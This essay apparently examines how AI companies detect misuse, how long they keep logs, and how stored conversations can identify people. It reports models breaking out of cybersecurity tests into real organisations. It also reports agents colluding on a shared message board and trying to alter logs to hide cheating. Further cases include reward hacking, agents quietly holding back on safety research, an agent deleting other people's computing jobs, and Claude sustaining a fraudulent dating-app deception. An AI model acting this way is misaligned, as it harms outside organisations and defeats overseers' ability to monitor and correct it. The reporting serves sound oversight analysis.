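Anthropic has published the most detailed tests. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the company offered bounties to people who could defeat its classifiers. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get Claude to answer most of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against lists of details a harmful answer would need. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. A method that succeeded on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

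| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers, which judge request and reply separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade of such classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The newer designs look about twice as hard to beat, but the difference could be partly chance because the counts are only two and five vulnerabilities. The final system, which adds a probe of the model's internal activity, did best. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. It may still be breakable, since experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

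Evading a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but this fell to 49% and 32% under two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older classifiers.

These tests measure how much work it takes to break the system. They don't show what share of real harmful requests the classifiers stop, which is very hard to measure because missed requests aren't flagged. They also use plainly forbidden questions, so they reveal little about whether the classifiers would catch a fraudster whose every message looks like small talk.

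Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested probes on requests related to cyberattacks. Existing designs that worked on short prompts did much worse on long ones, so the researchers built new designs for long prompts. Long inputs are increasingly common because an agent may work for hours in one session. OpenAI's developer guides explain what happens when a safety check is triggered, but not how often the checks are wrong. The companies don't use a common test, so nobody can say whose classifiers are best.

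### What the classifiers refuse by mistake

Anthropic says its 2025 classifiers raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points, while the 2026 system had a total refusal rate of 0.05%.

But Anthropic chose much broader safeguards for its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5. When the model came out in June 2026, Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of requests, because a session can contain many requests. If each request has a 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of 50-request sessions will have at least one trigger.

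Some of these refusals are deliberate. Anthropic describes blocking a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this margin covered almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. A less capable model answered the blocked questions instead.

In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut these switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. The classifier still blocks toxicology, so the graduate student who asks how a nerve toxin works may well get the weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but it doesn't say how many either version misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change that helped harmless users also let more dangerous requests through.

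The safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic says they are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

### A blocked grant application

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a few dozen operations that the company disrupted. One of these cases began when a live classifier detected misuse.

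In May 2026, the classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a virus that causes weeks of fever and pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can help people design vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's staff still investigated the request, partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

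They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent the scientists' requests through a service with zero data retention (ZDR), which hid the content of those requests. But its developers had also used Claude through other accounts to build the platform, and in those conversations they discussed their academic customers' frustration with the classifiers. The developers had responded by using another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

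Live screening alone would have stopped the application but left the platform running. Anthropic doesn't say how long the platform had operated before May. The investigation seems to have depended on records outside the ZDR service, which supports the argument that some misuse is visible only in stored logs. But investigators already had a specific reason for suspicion, so the case also supports a narrower rule than storing and searching everything.

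The investigation had limited success. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The virus research continued, and Claude later helped edit written work that came out of it.

In another case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this subject, so the researcher used two of the weakest models. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical. Live screening didn't stop the project, but it probably made Claude much less useful to it.

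### Fraud that looks like conversation

A company in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to chat with users as many of the people on them. The apps told users that everybody they met was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 real people chatted with more than 4,700 fake profiles, and Claude wrote about 2.4 million messages. Users had to pay to continue once they ran out of free messages.

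Live screening seems to have had no effect. The operator's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed either the deception or the charges. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

This is one of the clearest public examples of misuse that a classifier can't detect by checking one exchange at a time. But Anthropic may not have needed the text of the conversations to find it. Most of the accounts used networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch those. The company doesn't say how it first noticed this operation, or how long it had run before April.

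Claude was also better at refusing open requests than disguised ones when an Iranian operator used it to build malicious software. It refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the work into smaller tasks. A group in Yemen working on guided missiles also spread its requests over many sessions, so that no single session showed the whole purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong.

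### Memos to an unknown boss

OpenAI's October 2026 report on influence campaigns describes a fake research centre that Russian operators seem to have run in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The centre hired local people, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for.

The operators used ChatGPT to produce some fake leaked documents, but according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used it to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material.

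A live classifier would struggle to flag a memo about last month's work, since millions of office workers ask for help with such memos. The memo is very useful to an investigator, though, because it may describe what the operation did outside ChatGPT. But people reporting to a boss have reasons to exaggerate, so the memos need confirmation from other sources before they can serve as evidence of the Russian campaign's reach. OpenAI gave that campaign its highest rating so far, Category 5.

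### Tips from outside

Some investigations began with outside tips rather than a classifier or a search of the logs. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries. Anthropic also found a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI.

A tip gives the company a reason to look at particular accounts, so even a strict rule requiring suspicion before a search would allow these investigations. Investigators still need stored records. If a tip arrives three weeks after the last message and the company deletes logs after seven days, they will have account data but no conversations.

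In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a business's stolen API key for about three weeks. In another, a political hacker ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. A log that kept only the last seven days would have shown only part of either operation at any one time. That might have been enough to detect a busy attacker, but not to identify all the victims.

Anthropic has also searched without a tip about a particular person. It examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and the great majority gave no grounds for concern. Some could also have helped a weapons programme, which made the search useful to Anthropic's investigators.

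### How weak signals add up

A calculation shows why companies want to compare requests over time. Suppose a service has ten million accounts, each making 100 requests in 30 days. One hundred of those accounts are malicious, and each malicious account makes 20 harmful requests. The company has a weak signal that fires on 30% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones.

There are 2,000 harmful requests, so the signal produces 600 correct flags. But the nearly one billion harmless requests produce about a million false flags, so only about one flag in 1,700 is correct. At one minute per flag, reviewing them all would take more than 16,000 hours.

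Now suppose the company counts flags by account and looks only at accounts with four or more. If each request has the same chance *q* of a flag, and flags are independent of one another, the chance that *n* requests produce at least four is

P(4 or more) = 1 − Σ C(*n*, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*), where the sum runs over *k* = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of *n*. For a malicious account with 20 harmful requests and *q* = 0.3, the probability of being flagged is 89%, so the rule catches about 89 of the 100 malicious accounts. For an innocent account with 100 requests and *q* = 0.001, the probability is less than four in a million, so the rule flags about 36 of the ten million innocent accounts. The same weak signal now produces a list of about 125 accounts, about seven in ten of them malicious.

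Some innocent people regularly trigger flags. Suppose 1,000 of the users are security researchers, who study attacks to prevent them, and 5% of their requests trigger a flag. Each has a 74% chance of reaching four flags, which adds about 740 innocent accounts to the list. This brings the list to about 870 accounts, of which only about one in ten is malicious.

This is still much better than one flag in 1,700. At 20 minutes each, reviewers could check 870 accounts in about 290 hours. But they would be opening the records of nearly 780 innocent people, most of whom were doing useful work. The real number could be higher, because innocent people's flags tend to cluster. For example, Anthropic used its Clio tool to find that its classifiers had wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players, who presumably write about monsters often enough to be flagged more than once.

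Vetting would help more than a better counting rule. If the company could vet and exempt 900 of the 1,000 researchers in advance, about 74 researchers would remain on the list, and nearly half the listed accounts would be malicious. Anthropic already runs a programme that verifies life scientists and gives them looser safeguards. Researchers give up some privacy by proving who they are, but they do so knowingly. The company would also have to watch for criminals who steal a vetted researcher's account.

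### How much history the count needs

The period the records cover matters a great deal in this example. If an attacker spaces 20 harmful requests evenly over 30 days, any seven-day period contains only about five of them. Four of those five would have to trigger the weak signal for the account to appear on the list.

| Records kept | Flags required | Malicious accounts caught, out of 100 | Innocent accounts flagged, excluding security researchers |
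|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 | About 89 | About 36 |
| 7 days | 4 | About 23 | About 1 |
| 7 days | 2 | About 96 | About 19,000 |

With seven days of records, the company must either miss most of the attackers or accept a very large number of false alarms. The difference between seven and 30 days would be smaller if the signal were stronger or if the attackers did all their work in one weekend. The numbers in the table follow from the assumptions, so they illustrate why retention can matter but don't show that 30 days is right for a real service.

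The count also doesn't require storing conversations. A company could run the signal live, delete the text and keep only a tally of flags for each account. This would protect privacy much better than keeping 30 days of chats. OpenAI's rule that cuts off organisations after repeated high-risk requests already relies on stored scores.

A tally gives reviewers nothing to read, though, and the company can't re-scan deleted text with a better classifier. If it kept only the text of flagged requests, reviewers could read those, but the company still couldn't re-scan the rest.

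Neither approach works well if the attacker keeps changing accounts. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced false political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Someone who spread 20 harmful requests across 20 accounts would never reach four flags on any of them, however long the company kept its logs.

The company then has to work out which accounts belong together. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to one attempt to copy the model behind ChatGPT. Anthropic says it looks for irregular patterns in metadata, such as account and connection details, to find the networks behind similar attempts on Claude. For this kind of misuse, the most useful record may be how people paid or connected, which a company can keep without storing what they wrote.

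### Harms that appear only in bulk

A chatbot can cause harm with no criminal involved, by encouraging a person's false beliefs or making decisions the person would be better off making themselves. One such conversation may look like an exception, so a company needs to examine many to learn whether it has a problem.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used automated analysis designed to protect users' privacy to find conversations that could leave people with less control over their own beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, their value judgements in about one in 2,100, and their actions in about one in 6,000.

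Even these low rates correspond to more than 2,000 cases in the sample, if none of them overlap. The classifier measured the potential for harm, since a conversation rarely shows what the user did next. Users also tended to rate the worrying conversations more favourably than others, so waiting for complaints would be a bad way to discover the problem.

OpenAI published similar estimates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

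OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, about a third of the people in the 0.15% estimate would have been included by mistake. The estimates are good evidence that many people in distress use ChatGPT, but weaker evidence of how many.

A person who is planning suicide needs a good reply immediately, which live screening can help provide. A bulk study of last week's conversations comes too late for that person, but it can help the company train its next model to reply better. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on such training and said that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% to 80%.

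Both studies support aggregate analysis more than long retention. Sharma and colleagues needed only one week of conversations, and didn't need to know whose they were. Repeating the study every few months would show a trend without the company keeping everybody's chats in between. To intervene when a particular user seems dangerous, however, a company has to identify the person and decide what to do. Detection alone may not be enough. Months before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI banned the attacker's account but didn't tell the police.

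### What company reports cannot show

Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases for its threat report, and acknowledges that they "aren't typical misuse". They are also a small selection. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026. Perhaps live classifiers or simple account checks caught nearly all the ordinary cases, and only the unusual ones needed an investigation. We can't tell from the total, because Anthropic doesn't break it down by method of detection.

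The appeals figures are also hard to interpret. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or more than one for every ten appeals. In the previous six months it had reversed about one for every 30. The company may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. Only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, and someone running thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to contest each ban.

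OpenAI also selects its cases. Most of the case studies in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) concern scams or covert influence campaigns. In August the company announced that it had disrupted a scam centre in Cambodia. The centre had used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Scams and influence campaigns may be the most common serious abuses of ChatGPT or just the ones OpenAI's investigators are best at finding.

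Even detailed accounts of misuse often omit what first alerted the company, so readers can't tell whether the logs were necessary. Anthropic says it found several operations through "internal investigations" or "internal detections", but either phrase could mean a live flag, a suspicious payment or a search of old conversations. A company could easily report which came first without helping criminals much.

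The larger problem is that nobody has published a comparison with a similar service that kept no logs. Comparing Anthropic's ordinary customers with its zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers wouldn't be enough. If Anthropic found less misuse among ZDR customers, the reason might be that those customers behave better, since Anthropic has to approve them first, or that Anthropic couldn't see what they were doing, as happened with the scientists on the covert platform.

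Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. Its report concludes that safe access to advanced biological abilities requires data retention, and it appeared in the same month the company was revising its unpopular retention rule. A company trying to sell zero retention would probably have chosen different cases, but that is no reason to disbelieve these, some of which include embarrassing failures of Anthropic's own safeguards.

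Harm can continue after an account is banned. One consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the software. But the system runs on local computers with a different AI model, so the ban did not affect it.

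## What log review has found about AI agents and failed safeguards

AI companies also keep records of their own models' work. In 2026, those records helped expose several failures that live monitoring had missed or never covered, including attacks by AI agents on real organisations and a safeguard against biological weapons that had been off for almost a year. Most of the logs came from tests, contractors and employees, so searching them had little or no effect on customers' privacy.

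### A search through 141,006 test runs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic started checking whether its own models had done anything similar. By the next day it had found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

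Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found that Claude got into the systems of real organisations in six of them. The six runs made up three incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that provided the test environment.

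In four of those runs, all affecting the same organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In a fifth run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. In the sixth, an unreleased research model broke into another company's application.

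The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to find it. When the company published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the transcripts, the attacks might never have been discovered.

The transcripts also contained the models' reasoning, which a victim's network records could not have shown. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but it carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Clearer instructions may help a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation, but they may do little for one that recognises its target is real and continues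 anyway.

However, reasoning text isn't perfect evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company accidentally trained some models on their own reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is really doing.

Nobody caught the attacks live because the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public products. The tests measured what the models could do without those safeguards. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

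Sampling works badly when so few runs matter. If a company reviews a random share *s* of its runs, the chance that it includes at least one of the six is

1 − (1 − *s*)^6.

Reviewing a third of the runs would give a 91% chance of including at least one run from an incident, but only a 9% chance of including a run from each of the three incidents, because two of them happened in a single run each. Anthropic had to search the full set to find all three.

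It also had to have kept the transcripts. A 30-day limit would have required deleting the April transcripts by the end of May, nearly two months before the search began.

### What the search led to

Anthropic built a live classifier that detects when a model aggressively tries to probe or escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also ran automated monitors over transcripts from its other recent internal tests of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out of its test system to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used configuration mistakes, but none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere.

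Outsiders still can't tell how complete the July search was. US Representative Greg Casar had asked Anthropic for information about the incidents, and in a follow-up letter in September his office complained that the company had not fully explained which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR and discussed giving METR access to all the transcripts, which would be a much better check than another statement from the company.

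Some of the relevant records belong to other organisations. In late July, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several companies' models, deliberately giving them internet access. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets without permission, and Mythos 5 took most of these actions. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the institute's transcripts when it published its Risk Report in mid-August, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has since asked outside testers to monitor their runs continuously and stop any that exceed the agreed limits. Its published list of practices doesn't include how long testers should keep their transcripts, which seems an odd omission after a search that depended on them.

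### The biological classifiers that were off

Anthropic uses outside vendors to find the contractors who rate its models' replies. About 50,000 of these contractors generated around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. During that time, the biological classifiers were off and the company recorded no flags.

The raw transcripts survived, though. Anthropic later instructed Claude Sonnet 5, a model that did not exist when the outage began, to check every message people had sent during that period for harmful biological content. According to The Next Web's account of the August 2026 Risk Report, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

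| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations that could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. Anthropic concluded that the outage was very unlikely to have increased the real risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short.

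That is probably right, but the review is weakest where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026, a person seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Dangerous questions from such a person would have looked like ordinary work. Yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Even if 35 of the transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 5% chance of missing them all. A small team could perhaps have read the other 348 in a few days.

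The scan also covered what people typed, so it could have missed a harmful conversation in which each request looked innocent. thezvi also disputes Anthropic's point about short conversations. Anthropic believes a person would need repeated help over weeks to make real progress towards a weapon, but thezvi argues that somebody who has solved all but one problem may need only one good answer.

Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also revised its February report, raising the rating for this kind of risk from very low to low.

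The outage also shows a weakness in deleting the text and keeping only a tally of flags for each account. Every tally would have been zero during these eleven months, and the company would have had no text to re-scan. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an engineer's commentary, recommends keeping the record of flags separate from the controls that block requests, so that switching off one leaves the other running. That would make a tally more trustworthy, but the company would still need regular test prompts to notice if the classifier itself stopped working.

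Even with every transcript intact, the review could only show staff what had already happened. If they had found that a contractor obtained weapon instructions in June 2025, the contractor would by then have had them for most of a year.

### OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face attack

People at OpenAI did notice signs of trouble in time. The company was testing several models, including a research model it never intended to release, on a very difficult cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Over several weeks, agents that should have worked separately began to leave each other messages and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Some eventually broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

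| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI detected | How it responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a shared message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
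| 5 July | After an internal service failed, staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the known weaknesses and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No detection while agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity | OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs and, a day later, found the link to Hugging Face |

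The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the first observation about six weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", although the technical report published with it says only that they "could have".

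The test's purpose helps explain the decision on 27 June. Models in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so suspicious network activity may have looked like a model doing the assigned task. The staff on call would also have needed to know about the May observations to see a pattern, and OpenAI's technical report describes no system that would have linked the two. The July alert was much less ambiguous, since somebody had seized control of a service that the tests relied on. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests within two days, without understanding that its agents had been working together.

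OpenAI almost missed the connection to Hugging Face as well. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. The companies had each been investigating the same incident, and they needed both sets of records to realise it.

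### What OpenAI learned from the logs afterwards

OpenAI learned much from the later log review that the alerts had not shown. It used automated monitors to examine its models' reasoning, actions and final outputs in millions of past training and test runs. The monitors detected an increase in cheating and in attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had sometimes rewarded this behaviour by mistake, because it scored the model on whether it completed the task, regardless of how.

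The records also suggested that the agents had gone so far because they had impossible tasks and very large reasoning budgets, which gave them plenty of time to look for ways round those tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely.

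Some models tried to alter or erase their own outputs and message logs so that the automated graders wouldn't see they had cheated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. That is reassuring for this investigation, but the attempts are still a reason to store an agent's log where the agent can't write to it.

OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not monitor these tests. It has since calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this type of behaviour after studying the incident. A test on an incident the developers had not seen would better show whether the system will detect the next one.

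An alert one day before the break-in would still have arrived after three earlier warnings, so OpenAI's change to its response rules may matter more than its better monitors. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, whereas in June the test continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it.

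The rule will take up researchers' time, since many severe alerts will probably be mistaken, and there will be strong pressure to dismiss them. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use too long. OpenAI says it is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert.

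### A notebook and a missing record

People sometimes find a problem only because they read what an agent wrote. In one experiment at Anthropic, several Claude agents were looking for training data that would seem harmless to monitors but make a model misbehave. One agent had doubts about the task and wrote in a notebook shared by all the agents that it would stop inventing new methods and only improve existing ones. The others followed its example.

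The automated scores still looked normal. After three days, somebody wondered why progress was slow, opened the notebook and found the explanation. The agents' reluctance may have been reasonable, and thezvi sees the episode mainly as a process failure. But Anthropic wants to know when its models hold back on safety research, and here the notebook recorded both that the agents had held back and why.

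Anthropic had no such record when another agent destroyed some of the company's work. The company did not log the AI use of one employee, who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. That agent started others, which were also outside the monitoring system, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the deletion because the jobs were missing.

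Anthropic's explanation, that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, may well be true, but nobody can check it. The agent could have misread a list of jobs, in which case the company should give agents clearer information and narrower permissions. Or it could have recognised that the jobs belonged to other people and deleted them to free up computers for its own task. That would mean the company has a problem with how it trains the model, and the same behaviour could appear elsewhere. According to ai.rud.is, new controls would very likely have prevented this incident, but monitoring of internal use remains partial.

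A log of the agent's actions would have settled most of this with very little loss of privacy. It would have contained some of the employee's instructions, but those were about work and given on the company's computers.

### How far the lessons apply to users' conversations

In the two Anthropic cases and at OpenAI, the most relevant live safeguards were off or had never covered the traffic, so the cases don't show what a working live classifier misses. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Customers' conversations normally have these protections, so the incidents are better evidence for keeping records of unprotected tests than for searching everyone's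 chats.

Classifiers can also fail on customer traffic. If they failed on traffic covered by a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the AI company could look for misuse afterwards only if the customer had kept its own logs.

Log searches are also likely to be less accurate on users' conversations than on tests. In a test, the company can give a monitor a list of the systems the model may attack. If the model scans a port (checks whether a computer accepts a certain kind of connection) on any other system, it has plainly broken the rules. When a user asks how to scan a port, the company has no such list and has to guess whether the computer belongs to the user, an employer or a victim. Anthropic quickly found six bad runs among 141,006, but that is weak evidence of how well it could find six criminals among as many users.

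Mistakes would also harm ordinary users more than contractors. Staff read the 62 contractor conversations outside red-teaming and found no clear misuse. The intrusion was slight, because people paid to talk to a model can expect the company to look at the results, although many could talk freely and some may have mentioned their own lives. If the 62 conversations had come from ordinary users, some might have been from nurses asking about an infection or people frightened by their symptoms, and a stranger would have read them to establish that nothing was wrong.

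Anthropic searched its own stored transcripts to learn what an agent looks like when it leaves its test environment, then built a classifier to detect this live. A company could run a similar classifier on customers' agents without storing any conversations. This approach suits dangerous behaviour by models, because a company can provoke that behaviour in its own tests. It is less useful against fraudsters and spies, whose methods a company mostly learns by investigating them.

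The lesson from the deleted jobs applies more directly, because many businesses now give agents access to their files and systems. If an agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, the hospital will need to know what the agent did and what instructions it had. The hospital can keep a log of both itself and share the relevant part with the AI company. It has a stronger interest than anyone in keeping the log safe, and its patients' details can stay under its control unless the investigation needs them.

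A company that wants to keep users' conversations longer should also have to show that it acts on the alerts it already gets. It could publish how long its staff take to decide on a severe alert, how often they let the activity continue, and how often they later regret doing so. OpenAI already had the evidence on 27 June, and another month of logs would not have changed the advice to carry on.

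## Whether people can be identified from stored conversations

Companies that keep or share users' conversations often promise to de-identify them first. De-identification protects people less than it seems to, because a conversation can identify someone without containing any names.

### Why removing names is not enough

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they live in a certain city of 100,000 people, work as a firefighter and have multiple sclerosis. If 1 person in 500 there is a firefighter and 1 in 1,000 has the disease, the expected number of people with both is

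100,000 × 1/500 × 1/1,000 = 0.2.

The writer is a firefighter with multiple sclerosis, and the expected number of others in that city is 0.2. The chance that there are no others is *e*^−0.2, or about 82%, so anyone who finds such a person there has probably found the writer.

The calculation assumes that the job and the illness are independent, which they may not be. Illness can force people out of a job, which would make the combination rarer, but some jobs cause illness, which would make it more common. If the disease were five times as common among firefighters, the expected number of other people who fit the description would be one, and the chance that the writer was unique would fall to 37%. If the writer also mentioned a detail true of only 1 person in 50, the chance would rise to 98%.

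Identifying a person from a unique set of facts still requires a source that connects those facts to a name, such as a news story about a firefighter raising money for a charity. Finding one used to take hours of skilled work for each person, and most people were safe because nobody would bother.

### From AOL and Netflix to AI agents

In 2006, the internet company AOL published logs of its users' searches without their names. Two years later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could match anonymous film ratings published by Netflix to public profiles on the film website IMDb.

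*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) revisited both cases with AI agents. In the Netflix test, an agent received a few of a person's ratings, with some of the stars and dates altered, and had to find that person among 1,000 anonymous records. With eight ratings, the 2008 method and the agents all succeeded at least 97% of the time. With two, the 2008 method found 56% to 60% of people, GPT-5 found 79% and Claude 4.5 found 53%. The agents were not consistently more accurate, but they needed only general instructions in ordinary language, whereas experts had designed the 2008 method for this kind of data.

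For the AOL test, the researchers chose 40 search histories with repeated clues about places, jobs or interests, and left out any in which people had plainly identified themselves. An agent with web access named 10 people, and the researchers found public evidence to support each match. Because the researchers chose histories rich in clues, the result doesn't show how often the agent would succeed on search logs in general. The agent could name these people 20 years after they typed their searches, and a company can't delete copies of a dataset that outsiders already have.

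### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

In December 2025, after redacting some details, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A language model with web search matched six of them to specific publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the publications were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have only one author. A paper with several authors only narrows the search to that group.

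Other researchers also tried to identify people from these interviews. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on interviews with 33 of the scientists and judged that it had named nine correctly and two wrongly. It gave no name for the other 22. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 consistent matches.

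These results amount to 25%, 27% and 3.4% of the interviews tried. The first two rates are higher mainly because those studies tried only scientists who had talked about their past research. None of the researchers had a list of the participants to check against. Wen and Li generally required an agent to name the same person in at least three of four runs, but an agent can make the same mistake three times.

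Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and it called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet its AI interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic could keep that promise in its own reports but couldn't guarantee that everyone who downloaded the transcripts would do the same. Li notes that some scientists had criticised colleagues or admitted doubting their own technical skills.

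### Tests with known answers

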